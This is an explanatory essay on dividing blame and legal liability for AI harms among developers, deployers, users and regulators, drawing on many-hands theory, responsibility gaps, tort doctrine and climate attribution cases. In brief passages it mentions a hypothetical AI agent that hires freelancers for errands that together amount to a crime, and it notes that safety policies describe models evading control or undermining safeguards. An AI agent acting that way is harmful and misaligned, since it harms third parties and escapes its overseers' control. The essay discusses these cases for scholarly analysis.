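# Dividing blame for AI harms among developers, deployers, users and regulators

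## What has to be divided, and among whom

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, several parties have usually contributed. One firm trained the model, the part of the system that learned from data and produces the output. Another firm may have built that model into a product. A person or a company used the product, and a government decided which rules, if any, it had to meet. Moral philosophers ask which of these parties deserve blame, and courts decide which of them must pay. Courts and scholars have already argued over the same division for harms from cigarettes, opioid painkillers and greenhouse gas emissions.

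By June 2026 almost half of US adults had reported using generative AI chatbots, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. Because so many people rely on a handful of models, one flaw can injure customers of many different products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, gives two reasons to doubt that existing law can cope. Victims struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is shared among model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

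### The four parties

The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and decides how to test and release it. It controls the training and the built-in safeguards, and it knows the model's limits and the failures found in testing, but it does not know how the model will end up being used. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use in a product or service. It controls the product's design and knows the setting in which harm would occur, but it is often smaller and less technically skilled than the developer. One firm can be both, as when a company offers the public a chatbot that runs on its own model. The user is the person or firm that operates or relies on the product. Users control whether to act on the output, and they know best what they want it for and how serious a mistake would be for them, but they may not know about flaws that the developer found long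 before.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody in the supply chain fully understands how the whole system works. It gives three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the user. The supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know it created the risk. The risk may also come from the interaction between two firms' technologies and appear only once the finished system is in use. A rule that assigns all the blame to one party therefore makes that party answer for things it could neither see nor change.

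The regulator is the public body that sets and enforces the rules. It decides whether a firm may sell a product, and on what conditions, but it usually knows less about the technology than the firms it oversees. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect this gap to be large for advanced AI.

The European Union's AI Act uses these terms differently. Its "provider" is the developer of an AI system, and its "deployer" is the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.

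The victim may be the user or somebody who did not use the system, such as a person whose savings a fraudster steals with a cloned voice. The difference can affect compensation, because many courts reduce the award if the victim was careless.

The AI system is not on the list, since the law does not treat it as a person and it has no money to pay with, but people still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors in invented accidents involving AI, and 69 of the 190 who passed the attention checks (36%) gave some of the fault to the system. After being told that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, participants divided the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user picked up part of its share, though one might have expected the deployer to absorb it all. That figure overstates the bias against victims and users, because some participants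 scaled up everybody's share in proportion. The victim or the user picked up more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers. Participants answered a survey individually, without deliberating as a jury would, but the result is a good reason to identify who can bear fault before dividing it.

### Blame, payment and prevention

The word "responsible" has at least three meanings in disputes about AI harm.

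Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for what one did or failed to do. Most philosophical accounts require some causal link to the harm, some knowledge of what might follow, and the freedom to have acted otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or repair it. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair harm from now on, whoever caused it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a parent is responsible for caring for a child and an employee for doing a job, before anything has gone wrong.

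A party can bear any one of these without the others. If a delivery driver carelessly causes a crash on company business, the employer may be liable even if it chose and trained the driver with every care. A motorist who reads messages at the wheel and gets home without hitting anyone deserves blame, but nobody has an injury to sue over.

Governments are the most important case for AI. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that states deserve blame for letting sweatshops operate within their borders. But a state blamed for allowing harm often pays no compensation. In the United States, for example, people harmed by a federal employee can sue the federal government only on the terms Congress set in the Federal Tort Claims Act.

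Young's main argument concerned people who are neither blameworthy nor liable. Shoppers in rich countries did not run the factories that made their clothes, and nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular purchase. Young argued that shoppers still share a duty to help change the system, because their purchases help sustain it. This duty was meant to add to ordinary liability, so a factory manager who breaks labour law is still guilty. In practice, a duty that millions of people share is hard to enforce against any one of them, so the idea is more useful for explaining why a regulator or an industry should act than for deciding whom a court should charge.

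Keeping the three meanings apart shows what is wrong with two arguments. If a firm argues that it owes nothing because it did nothing wrong, it still has to show that the law makes liability depend on blame. A firm that considers the matter closed because it has paid ignores its duty to prevent the next injury. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned against this second argument in the 1990s. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing quotes her advice to "keep accountability distinct from liability to compensate", so that inquiry into what every party did continues even when somebody has already agreed to pay the victim.

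### The legal terms

Tort law covers wrongs for which an injured person can sue, as opposed to crimes, which the government prosecutes. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case.

Negligence is the ordinary ground for a claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, usually to take reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury. To prove causation, they must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the two were linked closely enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the result. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI developers already owe this general duty, and add that a court will usually treat obeying the regulations as necessary but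 not sufficient for avoiding liability.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm they cause even if they took care. The classic examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a town. A court could in principle apply it to the release of a very dangerous AI model, though judges have been reluctant to extend it to new activities.

Product liability makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw, a bad design or a missing warning. Lawyers often call this liability strict because the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture of strict liability and negligence that varies by state, since some of its tests closely resemble those for negligence.

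It is also unclear whether software counts as a product. Many courts have said it does not, and have treated programs as services or as expressions of ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes how a federal district court took a middle course in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot's conversations with a child. The court let the family pursue claims about the app's design, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but dismissed claims about what the chatbot had said. It also allowed claims against Google as the maker of a component, because Google's language model allegedly powered the chatbot. The ruling decided which claims could go forward and did not establish that either company was at fault.

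A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as public health or the use of a river. A government can sue to have the damage repaired. This kind of claim fits harms spread across a population, where each person's loss may be too small or too hard to trace to support an individual lawsuit.

Under comparative fault, the court gives each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the victim's award by the victim's own percentage. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss, for which a victim who is 1% at fault recovers $99,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, the same victim recovers nothing. Four states and the District of Columbia still apply that rule, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart* (2018, last updated in June 2026). Many other states compromise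 by reducing the award in proportion to the victim's fault until that fault reaches 50% or 51%, at which point the victim recovers nothing. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, objects in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026) that any such line is arbitrary, since a victim 49.9% at fault may collect a substantial sum while one 50.1% at fault gets nothing.

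Several liability and joint and several liability are two ways to handle another problem, a defendant who cannot pay. Suppose that in the same $100,000 case the jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich defendant and 98% on a bankrupt one. Under several liability each defendant owes only its own share, so the rich defendant pays $1,000 and the victim bears the bankrupt defendant's $98,000. Under joint and several liability the victim can collect the full $99,000 from the rich defendant, who must then try to recover the bankrupt defendant's share. Either way, someone who was only 1% at fault bears most of the loss. Some states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants with a large share of the fault.

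### The pharmacy case

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers an app that answers questions about medicines using a general-purpose model from a separate developer. A customer asks about a medicine, the app displays the wrong dose, and the customer takes it. The resulting loss is $1 million.

All four parties had a chance to prevent this harm. The percentages are assumptions for use in the later steps, and a real jury could assign different ones.

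| Party | What it did | Assumed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its tests had shown the error, and it told the chain only in a technical annex | 40% |
| Deployer (the pharmacy chain) | Removed the check by a pharmacist | 35% |
| User (the customer) | Ignored advice to ask a pharmacist | 10% |
| Regulator | Had exempted such apps from review | 15% |

The customer is both the user and the victim, so the 10% is the victim's own fault. The other three figures measure only fault, not how much of the harm each party caused or how much each will pay. A court may have no power to make the regulator pay anything.

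Real courts and agencies face similar problems. Like Google in *Garcia*, the developer supplied a component of somebody else's app. The customer's lawyers would have to decide whether the wrong dose is a design defect or merely content the app produced, because the *Garcia* court treated those two kinds of claim very differently. On the exemption, the US Food and Drug Administration has described AI products as lying on a spectrum, from those outside its authority to those at the centre of it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency admits this spectrum confuses users.

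Getting from these facts to a defensible division takes four steps.

1. Decide who can be blamed. This is harder than it looks, because of what philosophers call the problem of many hands: when many people each contribute a part, it can be difficult to find anyone responsible for the outcome.
2. Work out who caused what, and how much of the harm belongs to each contributor.
3. Ask what weakens or strengthens each party's share. The customer had a warning, the chain had a technical annex, and the developer and the chain can both point to the regulator's exemption. They may also argue that people depend on the product too much for the law to burden it.
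4. Turn the shares into payments, which depends on whether the court can charge every party, whether each can pay, and which of the rules on shared liability applies.

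## Deciding who can be blamed when many people contributed

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where people usually respond to the problem by blaming the person at the top or the group as a whole. He rejected both responses and proposed judging each official by their own actions.

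### The boss, the group and the individual

A leader who did not know about a wrong, and had no reason to know, does not deserve blame just because of the job title. Blaming the leader can also protect everybody else. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences and so cuts short the search for other people at fault. Company bosses sometimes face heavier consequences. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* recounts how Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, quickly resigned after the company's emissions cheating came to light, accepting responsibility but denying wrongdoing. His resignation still left open who had designed and approved the cheating.

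Blaming only the organisation makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused, so an official who fought a bad policy is judged the same as the one who drafted it. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but he argues that this is not enough, because individuals bear much of the punishment and have to carry out the reforms.

Thompson's test has two parts. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Nearly everybody in a large organisation can offer an excuse on one of these grounds, so the result depends on which excuses are accepted. Thompson (2017) goes through the common ones in *Designing Responsibility*.

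"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true at work, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose either of two managers at an AI developer can approve a release alone, and both do. Neither approval was necessary, but each would have been without the other, so by Thompson's test both managers helped cause the release.

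Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. Even executives who did not foresee a subordinate's exact mistake can be blamed for it if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

An official who says "I had no choice" usually had options but disliked them all. Thompson's example is the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Perhaps regulators had to let companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to make those companies spend more on safety. Similarly, an official who could not keep medicine apps off the market might still have been able to require a pharmacist's check.

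It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly. After an oil spill, for example, particular people may clearly have failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well, even if no one clearly caused the environmental harm.

Thompson concedes that the damage from a disaster can still exceed anything its individual contributors could reasonably answer for, singly or together. His remedy is to decide beforehand who will answer for the way an organisation works. After a failure, investigators should separate personal errors from structural defects, then appoint named overseers to watch the structure and change it. He faults the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. Among other things, it blamed a "failure of imagination", from which readers could not tell whose job needed redesigning. The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge,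 but the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it.

Thompson wrote mostly about people inside one organisation or government. A developer, a pharmacy chain and a regulator have no common boss who could appoint an overseer for all of them, so his remedy is harder to apply to AI than his test is.

### Four ways computing makes it harder

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for software: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, restate them.

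The barrier of bugs arises when developers suggest that software errors are unavoidable, so that no particular error is anybody's fault. The same argument can now be made about chatbots' confident false answers. A developer may be right that it cannot eliminate such answers, but a firm still did not have to let the model answer questions about drug doses. Because errors are predictable, the decision about where to use the model is easier to criticise.

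People already tend to blame the computer, as the mock jurors surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues showed. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies encourage this. These policies, and the laws that build on them, describe dangers such as a model evading control or undermining its safeguards, which makes the model seem responsible for its failures. But people wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers and set the thresholds that trigger safeguards. Singhal argues that training combines all their work into one model, so when something goes wrong, people see only the model. He concedes that the model absorbs the blame "in explanation if not in law", and the same policies and laws do place duties on companies. His argument is therefore more useful as a warning to investigators than as proof that developers escape legal liability.

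Ownership without liability means companies own the software and profit from it without being held responsible for what it does. Unlike the other barriers, this one comes from legal rules and contracts, which legislators and courts can change.

The four barriers can operate together. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies them to a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. The US Food and Drug Administration later restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, which was useful for responding to future accidents, whoever deserved blame for the earlier ones.

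### Four conditions for blame

Blame usually requires a causal link to the harm, knowledge, the freedom to act otherwise, and wrongdoing. In the pharmacy case, every party arguably meets all four conditions, but small changes to the facts can make it seem that nobody is to blame.

| Person or firm | Changed facts | Condition that seems to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the developer | Found the wrong dose and reported it, but had no say over the release | Freedom to act otherwise |
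| Release manager at the developer | Could have stopped the release, but never received the engineer's report | Knowledge |
| Pharmacy chain | Got a technical annex that left out the error | Knowledge |
| Customer | Followed a dose that the app gave without advising a check | Wrongdoing |
| Official | Carelessly exempted the app from a review that would not have covered doses | Causal contribution |

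The outcome is still wrongful, because a business gave a customer dosing advice that somebody in the supply chain knew to be false, and the customer got hurt.

Thompson's treatment of excuses changes this picture considerably. The release manager and the chain cannot excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, because their ignorance was negligent. The release manager should have expected warnings to get lost in a large firm and should have asked for the test results. The chain was offering an app about medicines and could have tested it on the medicines it sells. The official deserves criticism for doing something wrong, but not for this injury, which the review would not have prevented. The customer is not to blame.

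The engineer is the hardest to judge. She could have resigned or gone to the press. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees count only alternatives that a person could reasonably take. Their example is a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death. Losing a job is a smaller sacrifice, and if the engineer had known that customers would be poisoned, many people would expect her to make it. If she knew only that one test answer was wrong, reporting it was probably enough.

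*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more narrowly than Thompson does. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their version arises when one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible. Thompson's version covers cases in which a guilty person exists but is hard to find. Better records and wider powers to demand documents can solve Thompson's problem but may not help with theirs.

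### Does anybody end up responsible?

The philosopher Philip Pettit made the best-known argument that a group can do something for which no member is responsible. Suppose three reviewers at a developer must decide whether to release the medicines app. Each believes it should go out only if its doses are accurate, its warnings are clear and it refers hard cases to a pharmacist. They vote on each point separately and release the app if each point wins a majority.

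| | Doses accurate? | Warnings clear? | Refers hard cases? | Reviewer's own view on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Procedure gives: release |

All three oppose the release, and it goes ahead anyway. Pettit concludes that none of them can be held responsible for it.

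Braham and van Hees call conclusions of this type too quick in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). Their *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) holds a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person could act intentionally and tell right from wrong, causally contributed to that feature, and had an alternative that made this contribution less likely. Any reviewer could have voted no on every point. Pettit's result assumes that this is not a reasonable option when it means voting against one's honest opinion on a single question. I find it strange to suppose that a reviewer may do nothing about a release she believes is dangerous. The reviewers could also have asked for a direct vote on the release.

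Their account allows for genuine voids, where nobody is responsible for an outcome. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each has to guess between Grand Central Station and Café Central. They guess differently and miss each other. Neither had a choice that would have made this less likely, so neither is responsible. This differs from the case of a developer and a pharmacy chain that each left the dose tests to the other, because they could have agreed in a contract who would run them.

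Braham and van Hees distinguish a void from what they call fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For instance, the developer might be responsible for the app's wrong answer, and the chain for the absence of a pharmacist who would have caught it. Each firm can be fully to blame for its own feature of the outcome, so fragmentation is different from spreading blame thinly. The climate cases raise the separate puzzle of tiny contributions to one large harm.

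A theorem shows that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and can never produce a void or fragment responsibility, then it has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any outcome regardless of what the others do. No single party controls all of an AI supply chain, so no arrangement of the chain can rule out both voids and fragmentation.

One of their examples shows how much the voting rules matter. Adapted to the three reviewers, it lets a single vote to block the app block it. If nobody votes to block, a single vote for delay delays it, and the app goes out only if all three vote for release. If all three do, each expecting the others to do the same, each is responsible for the release because each could have stopped it. If one reviewer votes to block instead, responsibility fragments. The blocker is responsible for every feature of the result, and the other two only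 for the fact that there was no delay. So a firm that wants its reviewers to answer for a bad release can give each of them a veto, though one overcautious reviewer could then stop a good product.

Braham and van Hees accept fragmentation because they would otherwise have to accept dictators or voids. A void would let culpable managers escape blame after a disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak. But fragmentation requires somebody to weigh one feature against another, and anyone trying to avoid blame can contest the weights. Juries face the same dispute when they divide fault into percentages.

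The theorem treats almost any feature of an outcome as morally relevant, which the paper acknowledges is a demanding assumption. It shows that a void or fragmentation can occur under some combination of choices and beliefs, but not how often. Although this is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfectly clean division of responsibility, it gives little reason to expect that nobody will be to blame.

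### Blaming the firm itself

The case of the three reviewers also gives a reason to blame firms. If the developer released an app that every reviewer opposed, the decision seems to belong to the firm and not to any of them. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) uses the term "autonomy thesis" for the view that a group may be morally responsible for a harm even if its members are not, or not to the same degree. Its defenders include Peter French, Christian List and Pettit.

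The view is attractive in the changed version of the pharmacy case, where the engineer knew about the error but had no power to hold the app back, and the release manager had that power but did not know. Judged as a single agent, the developer knew that the app gave a wrong dose and could have held it back, but released it. Judging the firm as a whole also stops it from gaining by keeping its knowledge and its authority in separate departments.

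Sceptics reply that groups cannot form intentions, so they cannot act or deserve blame as people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, almost everyone in the debate accepts collective responsibility as the sum of what the members did, but they disagree about whether it can be more than that. A firm has no conscience, and the shareholders, workers and customers who bear the cost of a fine may have done nothing wrong.

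Thompson doubts that it matters much in practice whether a company is a moral agent, since a court can fine it and the public can condemn it either way. That seems right for payment, but it leaves something out about blame, because people want to know whether they are condemning the developer or merely making it pay. A workable compromise is to treat the firm as having known what its staff knew in the course of their work, and to keep asking which individuals failed, just as we should after accepting a boss's resignation.

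Whichever side is right, the argument does not extend to a whole supply chain. A developer, a pharmacy chain, a customer and a regulator have no shared procedure for making decisions. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people, who neither cooperate nor have any other relationship, is not a further entity that could bear blame beyond what each member bears. Van de Poel and his co-authors call a set of agents an "occasional collection" if they have no common aim but can reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent harm. Their case study is manure processing in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community. Applied to AI, the idea supports a duty to organise, for instance by agreeing who tests what, but it does not make "the AI industry" a fifth party that could take the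 blame in place of the other four.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be no one to blame. Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but a learning machine can act in ways its maker could neither predict nor control, and blame requires some ability to do both. Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which no one meets the conditions for blame.

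*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent might hire people through a freelance website for errands that together amount to a crime. The workers may not know they are contributing to a crime, the user may have asked for something legal, the developer could not predict the plan, and the agent has no legal personhood or guilty mind. Krook proposes changing the criminal law, including through recklessness and strict liability offences.

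Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out Daniel Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to some human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, there is still no gap, because the demand that somebody be to blame was unfounded. The second half works for lightning, which no person causes, but it is less convincing for a commercial product, because a firm chose to release it and earned money from it, and victims are entitled to ask whether that choice was reasonable.

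*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* offers a related reply. It argues that responsibility gaps arise from how people structure delegation, and that responsibility remains human. This shifts attention from the machine's unexpected behavior to the earlier decision to rely on it.

List suggests instead that some AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, much as organisations can. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) find a precedent in maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they suggest that a court could likewise seize the operating funds of an AI agent whose owner has died or cannot be identified. The proposal makes sense for ownerless systems, but the pharmacy app has two solvent companies behind it, and making the app a defendant would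 mostly help those companies.

Other writers accept that responsibility gaps exist and ask people to take responsibility anyway. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that clinicians, medical institutions, programmers and their parent companies ought to do so for opaque medical systems. Finding the right people can still be difficult. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that automated cars often come from distributed networks with no clear hierarchy, which makes it hard to say in advance who is in command.

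The size of the responsibility gap depends on how much a person must foresee to be blamed. If they must predict the exact output, Matthias is right and the gap is enormous, because nobody predicts a chatbot's exact words. Thompson's standard requires only knowing that mistakes of a certain kind are probable. It is more plausible, since we already apply it to managers, who cannot predict exactly what their staff will do. Any developer or pharmacy should expect wrong answers about medicines, so the gap is small for the harms in the pharmacy case. It is larger where an agent does something of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, though it shrinks each time such an incident becomes public. Where nobody can be blamed, strict liability can still make somebody pay.

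### Long supply chains, and who gains from them

Blame is hard to assign when many people contributed to a harm, and AI can lengthen the chain of contributors. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among the firms that provide a model, the firms that build it into a system and the organisations that deploy the system. Such duties depend on each firm telling the next what it needs to know. The paper argues that AI agents widen the gaps between what the firms know, and that rules that rely on disclosure do not adequately address how responsibility is split among them.

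Its opening example shows why disclosure may not be enough. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop, which lost money partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Even if a developer honestly reports how a system performed in its own tests and a deployer reads the report carefully, the system may still fail in a new setting.

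A long chain of contributors can also help a firm avoid blame. A firm can easily shift some of the blame by passing a safety check to its customer by contract, or by disclosing a known error in an annex that few people will read. Firms may therefore involve many parties on purpose. Outsiders will rarely be able to prove this, since the same contracts and divisions of labour have ordinary business reasons, and specialisation often makes products better. But a court or investigator can usually do without proof of motive. On Thompson's test, a firm's ignorance is no excuse if the firm arranged it or negligently allowed it. The firm can be blamed if, with reasonable effort, it could have learned of the danger or passed on a clear warning.

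### What experts mean by "responsible"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on who is responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

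For each risk, the experts rated seven types of actor on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, also scored 4 to 5 on most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 to 3, and users were rated at most moderately responsible, although the experts considered these two groups the most vulnerable. The experts agreed most about who bore primary responsibility and less about ratings in the middle of the scale.

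It would be a mistake to turn these ratings into shares of blame, because the experts were judging who should address a risk, which is forward-looking responsibility. The study's definition also combines an actor's obligation to act, its capability and its causal influence, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate these. A regulator could score highly because it has the power to help, even if it did not contribute to any particular injury.

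The ratings also cannot be converted directly into shares of blame, because they do not have to add up to a fixed total and two actors can both score 5. Suppose the developer and the regulator each score 5, the deployer 4 and the user 3. Dividing each score by the total of 17 gives the user about 18% of the blame. But the scale starts at 1, so this method would also give a share to an actor rated "not at all responsible". Subtracting 1 from every score first avoids this and gives the user about 15%. Nothing in the survey favours one method over the other, or over a third that gives the user no blame.

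The panel is also skewed. Some participants nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and the researchers warn that people who answer surveys on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. The researchers describe the disagreements over responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not settle them.

The ratings do bear on blame in one way, since someone who had a strong duty to prevent a harm and did nothing has a harder time denying wrongdoing. In the pharmacy case, the panel's view of regulators would support the claim that the official should have taken the exemption seriously. An accuser would still have to show that the official had reason to know of the danger, could have refused the exemption, and would have prevented the injury by refusing it.

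## Measuring each supplier's part in a harm: the climate cases

Someone who has decided which parties deserve blame still has to work out how much of the harm each one caused. Researchers now estimate how much single companies contributed to climate change, even though billions of people and firms have emitted greenhouse gases, the gases mix in the air, and the damage may appear decades later on another continent. Such an estimate is called an attribution share, which is the fraction of a harm, or of its cause, that researchers trace to one contributor. A German court has considered whether a company could be made to pay on the basis of one.

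### From fuel sold to money lost

In 2014 Richard Heede, of a small American research group called the Climate Accountability Institute, used the production records of the largest coal, oil, gas and cement producers to calculate the emissions from their output. Burning a barrel of crude oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), so he would attribute about 430,000 tonnes to a firm that sold a million barrels. Heede traced 63% of the industrial CO2 and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers, which researchers call "carbon majors".

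Heede's accounts show who added gas to the atmosphere, but not what damage it did. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated that damage in money for 111 companies. They started with each company's emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel. They then ran a simple climate model with the world's actual emissions, and again without that company's. The difference is the warming the company caused. For Chevron it is about 0.025°C, out of more than 1°C of warming by 2020.

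They then used 80 runs of more detailed climate models to estimate how much hotter each region's five hottest days of the year become for every degree of global warming. Finally, they applied a statistical relationship between heat on those days and economic growth, drawn from regional records for 1979 to 2016. A tropical region loses more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on its five hottest days, while cool regions lose little or gain. The company's part is the losses in the actual world minus the losses in the world without the company.

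| Producer | Losses from extreme heat, 1991–2020 (trillions of 2020 dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 companies | 28 | 12–49 |

The top of Chevron's range is more than four times the bottom, but even the wider 99% range excludes zero. The estimates are less certain for single disasters, the usual subject of lawsuits. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, Callahan and Mankin's central estimate of the loss due to Chevron is $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The method also covers only heat, so people in western North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene did more than $50 billion of damage in 2024, could not readily use it, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess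 climate liability of fossil fuel majors*.

The answer also depends on when the counting starts. A producer responsible for 5% of global emissions since 1850 would account for $4.2 trillion of heat losses. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion if counting starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil's scientists made their first successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time a scientific consensus formed. There is no scientific way to choose the date, and whoever chooses it is deciding when producers should have known, which is one of the conditions for blame.

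A second study from 2025, *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues), examined 213 individual heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. It estimated how likely each heatwave was in the climate of its time and in the climate of 1850–1900, then divided the change among the producers. Climate change had made all 213 more likely and more intense, and the producers' emissions accounted for about half of the extra intensity.

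The study's most quoted numbers are easy to misread. Climate change as a whole made 55 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. The emissions of the former Soviet Union alone made 53 of them that much more likely, and those of the smallest producer, the coal firm Elgaugol, did so for 16. Carbon Brief's *Study link world's top oil and gas firms* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions did so for 51, although they made the heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average.

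These counts cannot be shares, since the Soviet and Saudi figures alone add up to far more than 55. They are so large because the heatwaves were almost impossible before industrialisation. Suppose a heatwave once had a one-in-a-billion chance in any year and now has a one-in-ten chance. A producer responsible for one ten-thousandth of that increase has added a chance of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original chance. A lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that the heatwave was virtually impossible without climate change and that this producer alone made it 10,000 times more likely, even though the producer's share of the increase is only 0.01%.

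The uncertainty is also large, because such extreme heat is rare in the records. The estimate of 55 heatwaves has a 95% range of 7 to 158. Karsten Haustein, a climate scientist at the University of Leipzig, nevertheless told Scientific American that "We absolutely can allocate blame, and we absolutely should." The study estimates only causal contributions, and blame also depends on what each producer knew and could have done. The largest emitter on the list is the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991.

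### The farmer and the power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz, a city in the Peruvian Andes. He co-owns a house below Lake Palcacocha, where a natural wall of glacial debris holds back meltwater. The wall broke in 1941, and the flood killed several thousand people. After a smaller overflow in 2003, the lake held just under 4 million cubic metres of water. By February 2016 it held 17.4 million, even though the authorities had installed pipes to drain it.

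In 2015, with support from the environmental group Germanwatch, Lliuya sued RWE, Germany's largest electricity producer, in its home city of Essen. He relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand that others stop threatening their property, regardless of fault, so he did not need to show that RWE had broken any emissions rules. He asked the court to declare that RWE must pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his house from a flood, because he estimated, drawing on Heede's accounts, that RWE had produced 0.47% of industrial CO2 emissions.

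The Essen court dismissed the case in 2016. It reasoned that the supposed danger would remain even without RWE's emissions, and that nobody could separate one company's gases from everybody else's. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed on the law. In its *Indicative Court Order and Order for the Hearing of Evidence* (2017), it asked experts to examine whether a flood really threatened the house and, if so, how much RWE's emissions had contributed. Judges and experts visited Huaraz in May 2022.

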